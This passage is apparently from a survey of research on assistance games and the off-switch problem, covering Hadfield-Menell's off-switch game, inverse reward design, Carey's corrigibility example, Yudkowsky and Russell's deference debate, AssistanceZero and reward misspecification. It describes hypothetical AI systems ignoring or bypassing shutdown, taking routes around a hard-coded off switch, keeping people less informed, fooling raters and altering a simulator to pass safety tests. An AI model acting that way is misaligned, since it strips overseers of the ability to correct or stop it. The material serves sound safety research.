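Problems in which two players hold different private information are usually extremely hard to solve computationally. This one is easier because only θ is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play its part in a best joint strategy by tracking only the current state and its probabilities for θ. The proof assumes that the two players agree on their strategies before the game starts, which real people and robots cannot do.

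### Paperclips and staples

The same paper contains a small game that Russell and Norvig later used in their textbook. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ dollars, with θ between 0 and 1. The robot at first considers every value in that range equally likely. The human goes first and makes two items, in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and the game ends.

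Suppose first that the robot has to move without seeing the human do anything. The average value of θ is 0.5, so 90 paperclips or 90 staples would have an expected value of $45. Fifty of each are worth $50 whatever θ is, so the robot makes 50 of each. A robot that was certain θ was 0.5 would do the same. In general, when a machine can't learn more about the objective, uncertainty about it makes no difference to the machine's behavior, because the machine can replace all the possible rewards with their average and act as though the average were the truth.

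It does make a difference once the human moves first. If the human ignores the robot and simply makes the more valuable item, two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.5 and two staples mean that it is below. The robot responds with 90 of the same item. A human who makes one of each signals that the two are worth about the same, and the robot responds with 50 of each. A human who foresees these responses can compare the totals:

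| The human makes | The robot then makes | Total value in dollars | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | $45.08 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | $51.00 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | $46.92 |

Making one of each is the human's best first move whenever 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth $1.02. By making one of each instead, the human gives up 2 cents but gets $4.10 more from the robot.

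The robot learns nearly everything it can use from the human's opening move. Seeing that move raises the average value of the robot's output from $50 to about $67.78, which matches to the cent what a robot that knew θ exactly would produce. Most of that gain doesn't require deliberate teaching, since a human who ignored the robot would still raise the average to $67.50. Teaching adds little in this game because θ falls in the middle range only about one time in nine.

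Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The expert demonstrator headed for the most valuable spot on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. The teaching demonstrator also passed through other valuable areas, and the robot did better afterward on every measure. Both demonstrators were algorithms, and the teaching one had an accurate model of how the robot would interpret its path, which a real person would have to guess.

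### Why an uncertain robot leaves its off switch alone

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied the same idea to the problem of the robot that disables its switch. A robot is considering an action with utility U for the human, and it has only a probability distribution over U. It has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can defer, by telling the human what it proposes and waiting. A rational human lets it proceed if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise, so deferring yields whichever is larger, U or 0. The expected values are:

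- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both 0 and U. Its average is therefore at least as large as both 0 and the average of U, so deferring is never worse than the other two options. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for a traveler. The assistant thinks the booking's value to the traveler is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that the traveler agrees, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that the traveler says no, which is worth 0. Asking therefore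 has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. That is 8 more than booking at once, because asking avoids the bad bookings, which have a 40 percent chance of happening and an average value of −20.

If the assistant is fairly confident, asking is still better, but only slightly. If U is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The advantage of asking shrinks to nothing as the assistant's remaining doubt disappears. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking a human who always decides correctly and loses something by asking one who might be wrong, which is why the coffee robot in Russell's argument with LeCun pressed the button.

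The result also requires the human's decision to depend on U. Suppose lightning might cut the robot's power while it waits. The lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, so waiting can't beat the better of the other two options. A person's decision to switch the robot off is useful to the robot because it is evidence that the action was a mistake.

### What happens when the human makes mistakes

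People do not always decide correctly. Suppose the traveler makes the wrong decision with probability e, approving a bad hotel or rejecting a good one. When the decision is right, the expected value of asking is 18, as before. When it is always wrong, the traveler turns down every good hotel and accepts every bad one, for an expected value of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Asking is therefore worth

18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e.

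This falls below 10, the value of booking at once, when e is greater than 8/26, or about 31 percent. The assistant can put up with a good deal of human error in this case because it starts out so unsure. The more confident assistant is much less tolerant:

| Assistant's range for U | Book at once | Ask, no errors | Ask, 10% errors | Asking stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 15.4 | about 31% errors |
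| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 36.4 | about 1.2% errors |

Few people get 99 out of 100 decisions right, so an assistant that is 90 percent sure the traveler will like the hotel would often calculate that it would do better not to ask.

Assuming a constant error rate is harsh because it makes disastrous mistakes as common as trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modeled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. This person approves an action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β set at 10, the traveler has a 1.8 percent chance of approving a hotel worth −40, but is nearly as likely to approve as to reject one worth −1. If U again ranges from −40 to 60, this traveler is wrong about 14 percent of the time, but asking is worth about 16.5. If the same number of errors were spread evenly across all values of U, asking would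 be worth about 14.4.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the advantage of deferring as

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The robot has more reason to defer when it is less certain and the human's decisions track U more closely, and less reason when it has a strong view and expects the human to overrule it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the robot's belief follows a bell curve, and shows that for any belief and any pattern of human error, the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

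Sometimes a robot should ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. But the same formula would lead a robot to override an adult if it overestimated its own knowledge or underestimated the adult's judgment.

Designers might try to prevent this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The paper tested that idea in a version of the game in which the robot gets a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched how noisy the reading was. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but past a certain point also made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

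The original game gives the robot a belief about U. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied a version in which the robot has to learn U from the person's choices. They proved that if the person sometimes errs, the robot will remain under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the person's utility. A standard neural network that outputs a single best estimate doesn't do this. They also showed that the way researchers collect preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Someone forced to choose between two options they cannot compare may choose differently the next time, and the robot will treat the reversal as an error.

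### What "provably beneficial" means

In *The Future of AI*, the slides for a 2021 Berkeley lecture, Russell calls machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve people's objectives. The "provably" in "provably beneficial" refers to a theorem which, according to Russell, shows in some cases that the human's expected reward is higher with the robot than without it, whatever the human's preferences turn out to be.

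In the hotel example, if the traveler never errs, an assistant that asks first produces an outcome of max(U, 0), which is never below 0, the outcome without an assistant. Even a traveler who hates the hotel loses nothing, whereas they could lose 40 if the assistant booked at once. If the traveler can make mistakes, a loss of 40 is possible even when the assistant asks first, and any guarantee covers only the average outcome.

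The theorem is about an idealized robot that solves the game exactly. It cannot show that a particular piece of software does so. Russell describes the assumptions behind it as "reasonable (if not strictly true)", and several of them do a lot of work:

- **The robot maximizes the human's expected utility.** Neth notes that a robot designed to give extra weight to the worst case can have reason to avoid information, including the human's answer.
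- **The robot is certain to update its beliefs correctly.** The proof closely resembles a 1967 theorem by I. J. Good, which says that free information cannot make a decision worse on average. Good's theorem requires a decision maker who is certain to apply the rules of probability exactly. Neth doubts that real systems could meet this condition, since exact updating is computationally intractable.
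- **The human knows what U is, and the robot receives the decision correctly.** A speech recognizer that mishears "no" as "yes" does the same damage as a traveler who gives the wrong answer.
- **Asking is free and does not change what the human wants.** An assistant that could talk the traveler into liking the hotel would be playing a different game.
- **The human's decision is the only remaining source of information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were another source, the robot might do better to disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself.

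The robot's prior must also allow for the preferences the human really has, a condition that critics soon attacked.

On these assumptions, the relationship between capability and harm reverses. Russell's slides contain the summary "Smarter AI => worse outcome" for machines with fixed objectives and "Smarter AI => better outcome" for the new design. In the hotel example, suppose a more capable assistant can do things that matter twice as much, for better or worse, so that U ranges from −80 to 120. If it acts without asking, the worst outcome doubles from −40 to −80. If it asks a traveler who never errs, the worst outcome is still 0 and the expected value doubles from 18 to 36. But the expected loss from human error doubles too, since the expected value of asking is now 36 − 52e. The error rate might also rise if the assistant's proposals become harder for people to judge. The claim that smarter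 machines produce better outcomes therefore depends on people being able to tell which proposals are good.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

In the off-switch game, a person can reject a bad plan. Often no one is there to do that, and the robot has only an objective its designer wrote in advance. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot treat this objective as another piece of human behavior and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

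In one example, a robot has to reach a pot of gold. The designer expects only dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which the designer never thought about. The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives straight in.

The proposed robot asks, in effect, which true objectives could have led a sensible designer to write this reward. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environment they are designing for. In symbols,

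P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well the robot would do by the true reward if it followed the written one in the training environment, and β is how skilled the designer is. If the designer secretly liked grass, a reward that keeps the robot off the grass would give a low V, so the robot can treat that possibility as unlikely. But there was no lava in the training environment, so V is the same whether lava is terrible, harmless or wonderful. The robot can conclude that the written reward contains no information about lava.

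It also needs a suitable way to act on that conclusion. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, and crossing it saves 2 points of travel time. The average value of the lava is 0, so a robot that goes by the average expects 2 from crossing and drives in. This is the same averaging that made uncertainty irrelevant in the paperclip game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each path by the lowest reward it considered plausible. Crossing then scores 2 − 10 = −8 and going around scores 0, so the robot goes around.

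They tested the method on simulated grid maps and counted how often the robot's path touched lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the simplest version, where the robot had a separate signal for each type of terrain, it avoided lava much better with the new method than when it took the reward literally. The method also helped against reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. In that test, two sensors that had always agreed during training gave different readings for lava, and one of them registered it as the target. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

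The method still worked when the robot had only raw sensor data and no signal for lava. It did worse when a program first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target and the designer based the reward on those labels. The program gave lava one of these three familiar labels, which hid much of the evidence that it was something new from the robot.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, points out that the robot needs a prior over the possible true rewards and a practical way to update it. This is manageable on a small grid with a few types of terrain, but the original method has to solve a planning problem as part of each inference, which becomes slow in complicated settings. The method also makes the robot cautious about good surprises. If it avoids everything its designer failed to mention, it will steer around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and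 colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to go back to the designer with questions.

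## From 2017: objections to the uncertainty proposal and attempts to build it

A robot that asks its designer questions benefits only if it can understand the answers. It interprets them using a model of what people might want and a model of how their behavior reflects what they want. Somebody had to write both models, and either can be wrong.

### When the robot's model of people is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences, then does what its current estimate of them favors. The paper proves that if the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's models are correct, the best such robot serves the person's preferences better than a robot that always obeys. It can gain this advantage only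 by disobeying, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right.

They then ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. The person cared to different degrees about ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. For example, if a robot's model of lunch orders covers price and speed but not allergies, someone who turns down the cheapest, fastest meal because of an allergy seems to be making a mistake, and the robot overrules them. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still reached the full advantage eventually.

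Milli and colleagues concluded that designers should give the robot's model too many features rather than too few. They also proposed a trial period, ten orders long in their simulations, in which the robot obeys everything and counts how many orders make sense under at least one set of preferences it can represent. If too few do, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This check helped when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

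An initial check would not catch a gap that develops later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how a system that modifies itself to score well on a narrow measure could discard concepts the score doesn't require, such as consent or deception. The system would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise. The argument is mostly theoretical, and nobody has yet confirmed it in deployed systems.

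Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a simpler fault, a sign error in the robot's code. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name of the assistance game.) The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. In one robot in ten, the sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 whatever the person wants, so nothing the person says can change its choice. It ignores even a shutdown command, because shutting down is worth only 0. The −50 outcome therefore occurs in 5 percent of all cases. Even if every other case brought the maximum of 2, the expected value would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so the person would do better not to use the robot.

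Carey then hard-coded the robot to obey the shutdown command. The person could now ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that started on the risky one, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But when Carey added a route where the command was unavailable, the faulty robot took it. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown didn't work reliably either. With a large reward, even the sound robots shut themselves down. With a reward equal to what the robot expected to lose, the outcome depended on whether avoiding the button brought a trivial cost or gain.

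None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. In *Human Compatible*, Russell addresses the problem of missing preferences by proposing that a machine give at least a small probability to every logically possible preference. Carey had already argued that reasoning over all possible worlds and preferences is intractable, so designers will have to use shortcuts, any of which may contain a bug. A broad prior also would not fix the sign error, which affects how the robot scores outcomes, not which preferences it considers possible. Carey urged researchers to look for shutdown mechanisms that rely on much less, such as one small, verified piece of code.

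### When the robot has learned all it can

Even a robot with sound models may stop deferring, because its doubt shrinks as it watches people. Suppose the travel assistant that began with a range of −40 to 60 for the value of a hotel has narrowed it to −5 to 55 after months of watching the traveler. Booking at once is now worth 25. Asking a traveler who never errs is worth 55/60 × 27.5, or about 25.2. If the traveler makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth about 25.2 − 25.4e. Booking without asking is therefore the better choice once the error rate is just over 0.8 percent.

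Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, he argued that it can affect a machine's behavior long before the machine finishes learning, because the machine can anticipate that point. In the assistant's original range, booking at once was worth 10 and asking a traveler who errs 10 percent of the time was worth 15.4. An assistant that could first work out the hotel's exact value by watching the traveler, and then decide alone, would get 18. If the watching reduces that value by less than 2.6, this is the best plan, but it fails if someone switches the assistant off halfway through. The assistant therefore has a reason to protect itself from being switched off while it is still uncertain.

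A designer could try to build a machine that expects to learn nothing more by watching people. Yudkowsky pointed out that such a machine would learn nothing from seeing someone reach for the off switch, so it would have no reason to defer.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the problem in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) The blog post describes a hypothetical AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the color. Once it learns that they like red, it has no more reason to let anyone stop it.

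Russell objected that an AI could become certain of such a wrong preference only if its designers had given every other preference a probability of zero. He also argued that watching and waiting is itself an action, so the machine has reason to ask permission to wait unless it is certain that waiting does no harm. He added that if the machine's final objective were slightly wrong and people got 99.9 percent of the possible value, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

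Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and that this can happen while it is still uncertain and its average guess is far from what people value. He agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly simpler than a full description of them. He also agreed that a perfect rule would produce a machine people could safely leave in charge, but said that machine still wouldn't let them switch it off.

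Russell's 99.9 percent refers to results, and a nearly complete description of preferences doesn't guarantee nearly perfect results. For example, a car whose objective omits only the passenger's comfort still brakes as hard as its tires allow. Yudkowsky did not prove that every learning rule people know how to write ends up far from human values. The blog's author concluded that the underlying disagreement is over whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. People lose little when deference fades if learning has gone well, because by then the machine is right more often than they are. But if learning has gone badly, the machine stops deferring when people need to switch it off.

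*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a machine watching people can remain unsure of their goals even when they are perfectly rational, if one action suits several goals. Suppose someone who wants tea has one best first move, filling the kettle, while someone who wants soup is equally likely to fill the kettle or chop an onion. If tea and soup start out equally likely and the person fills the kettle, the probability of tea rises only to two-thirds. The person can remove the doubt by teaching the machine. If people who want soup always start with the onion, and the machine expects this, it can conclude that someone who fills the kettle wants tea.

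### Whose preferences, and when

Russell's third principle makes human behavior the source of information about preferences, but people often act against their own preferences. Russell's example is a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose, so machines have to account for how people actually think. They also have to work out which larger plan an action belongs to, since someone who presses a key may be typing a word for a sentence in an essay.

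Astral Codex Ten adds that people may have no consistent utility function to find. Someone who spends the day writing and deleting an article while cursing the keyboard presumably doesn't prefer to spend it that way. If designers must choose the rules by which a machine interprets such behavior, the blog argues, they have only moved the problem up a level. Russell replied that this is progress, because writing an algorithm for square roots is much easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. The comparison is fair about effort, but anyone can check a square root by squaring it, and nobody has a comparable test of whether a procedure has found what a person really wants.

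Preferences also change over time. In 2022, Russell asked whether a machine should serve the person of that year, the same person in 2035 or some average of the two. If only later preferences count, changing the person may be easier than serving them. Suppose the best available hotel is worth 30 to the traveler, but a few weeks of well-chosen advertisements would make the traveler value a worse one at 40. The machine would then show the advertisements. Counting only present preferences would prevent this, but it would also hold people to views they might outgrow. Some change is necessary, since, as Russell notes, newborns lack the preferences of adults.

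When a machine serves several people, it has to compare their preferences. Suppose Ana values a seaside hotel at 60 and a city hotel at 0, while Ben values the seaside at 0 and the city at 50. The seaside has the higher total, 60 to 50. But doubling all of Ben's numbers would not change any choice he makes alone, so the machine can't determine from those choices whether the 50 should be 100, which would give the city the higher total. Russell lists this among the open problems, along with how to count the preferences of evil people and of people who mainly want more than their neighbors have.

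Russell leaves these as open research questions. Fixed objectives have the same difficulty, though, because a designer who writes one has already decided, perhaps without noticing, whose preferences count.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows and more. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, an assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Not running the code is worth 0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

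| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, a person with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and agrees. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a perfectly rational person and an assistant that shares that person's goals do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

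Here the assistant could tell the person which code it has. The person would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always ask. Garber and colleagues proved that this works in general if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. They also showed that partial remedies can backfire. In some games, adding one possible message makes an assistant that always asked hardly ever ask. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, giving the person more detail about the version raises the average result from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks less often. And if the person infers nothing from being asked, more information can make the results worse, so the assistant could have a reason to keep the person less informed.

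In these games, an assistant bypasses the switch because doing so gets a better result. Garber and colleagues see this as a possible problem because the payoff in the model may not include everything the person cares about. They also assume that there is a single decision, that the person is rational and that getting an answer has no downside, and they leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice. Still, a machine far more capable than its user would probably know many things the user doesn't, and could tell the user only some of them.

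### How learning from human feedback differs

Developers have trained most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers, developers train a reward model to predict which ones the raters will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The method shares one feature with Russell's assistance games: nobody writes the objective down, because the system infers preferences from human choices.

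Once the reward has been learned, developers usually treat it as fixed while the chatbot learns to maximize it. This brings back the standard model, with a learned objective in place of a written one. Developers may later collect new feedback and retrain the chatbot, but a robot in an assistance game does its own updating as it works.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points to two other differences. The reward comes from the rater's approval, so an answer that fools the rater gets as much reward as a good one. Raters also usually judge one answer at a time, which discourages the chatbot from asking questions. Suppose a user asks for a sorted list, with a 60 percent chance of meaning alphabetical order and a 40 percent chance of meaning order by date. If only a finished list counts and the chatbot has one turn, it does best by guessing alphabetical order, for an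 expected score of 0.6. If the conversation continues until the task is done, the chatbot can ask first, lose perhaps 0.1 for asking, and score 0.9.

In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for assistance over reward learning on similar grounds. As Garber and colleagues summarize it, a single system that both learns the reward and acts on it can develop useful behaviors such as active learning. Shah and colleagues also showed that once the human's way of behaving is fixed, the assistance game becomes a problem in which a single decision maker must act without seeing all the relevant information. Researchers already had algorithms for such problems, but large problems of this kind remained very hard to solve.

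### An assistant that helps build houses

Astral Codex Ten had objected that nobody knows how to build uncertainty about the objective into the training of a neural network. Russell replied that this was true only of systems based entirely on deep learning, and that AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go, also uses old-fashioned search. Two and a half years later, Laidlaw, Russell and their colleagues published an assistant that extends AlphaZero.

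The assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or broken and lose a point for each wrong step. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues improved the results slightly by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding an incentive to place the right ones. They warned that the first change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

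AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate which block belongs at each position in the person's plan and what the person will do next. A separate search program uses these estimates to compare possible sequences of moves. The assistant needs a simulated person to train with. Simulations that played almost perfectly were a poor match for real players and produced the worst assistants. The best simulation combined planning with imitation of five real players recorded over 18 sessions.

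Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that they trained using methods similar to those used for existing AI products. One predicted what the person would do next, like a program that completes code. The other also learned to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built, in simulation | Actions the simulated person needed | Helpfulness rating from real people, out of 5 |
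|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 2.3% | 240 | not tested |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The ratings come from 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break others like them.

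The study is small, and its comparison left out full training on human feedback, which is hard to apply to the game. The game also avoids most of the objections. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was roughly right. The scoring is exact, each player has only one plan, and the assistant has no off switch to disable. Still, the study shows that an assistance game with a huge number of possible goals is computationally feasible, which many researchers had doubted.

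Laidlaw and colleagues also outlined a version for chatbots. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would benefit from asking questions and have less to gain from fooling the simulated user. But its training would depend on how well the simulated user imitates real people and how well the judge recognizes success, and the judge's score would itself be a proxy for success.

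### Russell's position in autumn 2026

Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (November 2026) summarized an interview that Russell gave to ERR, Estonia's public broadcaster. Russell still proposed building AI systems that remain uncertain about their goals. He contrasted these with current chatbots, which learn to please users and may tell them falsehoods they want to hear. He added that when a system lacks information, it should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's. That partly answers the question of whose preferences count, but the system would still have to work out what humanity's interests are.

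Russell also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he considered difficult to build but necessary. It would need a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. For models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, he suggested that manufacturers build a lock into the chips that can't be removed. Both would have to work regardless of what the machine believes, unlike the incentive in the off-switch game, and so are much closer to what Carey asked for in 2017.

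## From 2020: tests of whether capability makes a wrong objective worse

The proposals to redesign AI, or to build shutdown locks into chips, assume that a wrong objective does more harm in a more capable machine. For a long time, the support for this assumption was mostly argument and anecdote.

The best-known anecdote comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned the boat-racing video game CoastRunners by trial and error. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent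 more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) uses the game to explain a common hazard of rewarding an agent before it finishes a task. Designers often add such rewards because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only at the end, but the added rewards can change which behavior is best. In an invented example, if a course has 40 targets worth 10 points each and a lap of the lagoon brings 30 points, hitting every target on the course brings 400 points and 14 laps of the lagoon bring 420. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which even a small reward for an intermediate step makes staying at that step forever the best policy.

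An agent that couldn't time its laps well would have scored higher by racing. This is one way that greater skill could turn a harmless flaw in the objective into a failure. But one agent in one game isn't enough evidence of a trend, and OpenAI called the result harmless and amusing.

### Why leaving something out can cost so much

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, worked out when an incomplete objective is certain to end badly. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but physical limits force trade-offs between them. The robot's proxy mentions only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps improving the proxy for as long as it can. They proved that this eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the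 proxy mentions, under two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for the person. Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one of the attributes missing from the proxy can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

For example, a news feed might affect only advertising revenue and readers' well-being. Total utility is the sum of the two, and the proxy is revenue. Each step of optimization adds 4 to revenue. The first step lowers well-being by 1, the second by 2, the third by 4 and so on, because the feed first uses up the ways of raising revenue that harm readers least.

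| Steps of optimization | Ad revenue (the proxy) | Well-being (left out) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | −5 | 11 |
| 5 | 20 | −21 | −1 |
| 10 | 40 | −1,013 | −973 |

Revenue rises at every step, so nothing prompts the feed to stop. Someone who checked the results after two steps would conclude that the proxy was working well.

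Both conditions matter. If well-being could not fall below 3, the feed would have to stop at step 3 with a total of 15, which is better than where it began. If every step lowered well-being by 1 point, instead of by twice as much as the previous step, the total would rise by 3 each time. Many everyday systems have something like a floor. For example, listeners who get bored with a music recommender that ignores variety can turn it off.

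Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that some remedies work within the model. One is a robot that keeps every attribute the proxy leaves out exactly as it was, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, such a feed would do nothing, because it can't raise revenue without lowering well-being. A robot whose proxy included several attributes could still trade them against each other. It is hard to build a robot that avoids side effects on a long and unknown list of things.

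Alternatively, the person can inspect the results at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly between inspections, always has a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, and never wastes resources, for instance by ruining well-being for a negligible gain in revenue. Without that last condition, there is no guarantee. In the example, the person should replace the revenue proxy between steps 2 and 3. Using both remedies together leads to the best achievable state, given diminishing returns. But the robot has to let the person change its proxy, and getting it to do so is the problem the off-switch game was meant to solve.

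### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information about human preferences a fixed objective must contain to be safe. They studied objectives that score outcomes, not actions, and an agent capable enough to find the best plan. Their main theorem sets a minimum:

bits of information ≥ D ÷ p

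Here D grows with the gap between acceptable performance and what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary objective. A capable agent has at most a probability p of being able to bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. Most outcomes will be unattainable, so the designer has to describe a great many acceptable ones as backups.

If acceptable performance is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields 0.001, and p is one in a billion, then D is about 4 bits and the minimum is 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of such outcomes. The alarming conclusion depends on these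 quantities, which nobody has measured.

The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. An extended version lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. A machine that has learned about people from their writing might generalize much better than that.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been benign and that designers can usually patch a failure once they find it. In their model, simple or random behavior is safe, and only a very competent agent causes a catastrophe. They imagine a utility company that scores a software agent on power outages and simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes the safety tests. A less skilled agent couldn't get its changes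 accepted.

They also proved what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about preferences is enough for some proxy to do better than an uninformed policy, if the agent optimizes it only moderately. The news feed follows the same pattern in its first few steps.

### Larger networks and a blocked on-ramp

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the claim by giving agents of different capability the same wrong objective. They used simulations of highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, along with the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a "true" reward for each environment and a total of nine proxy rewards. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, others substituted one measure for another, and one monitored traffic speed only near a merge.

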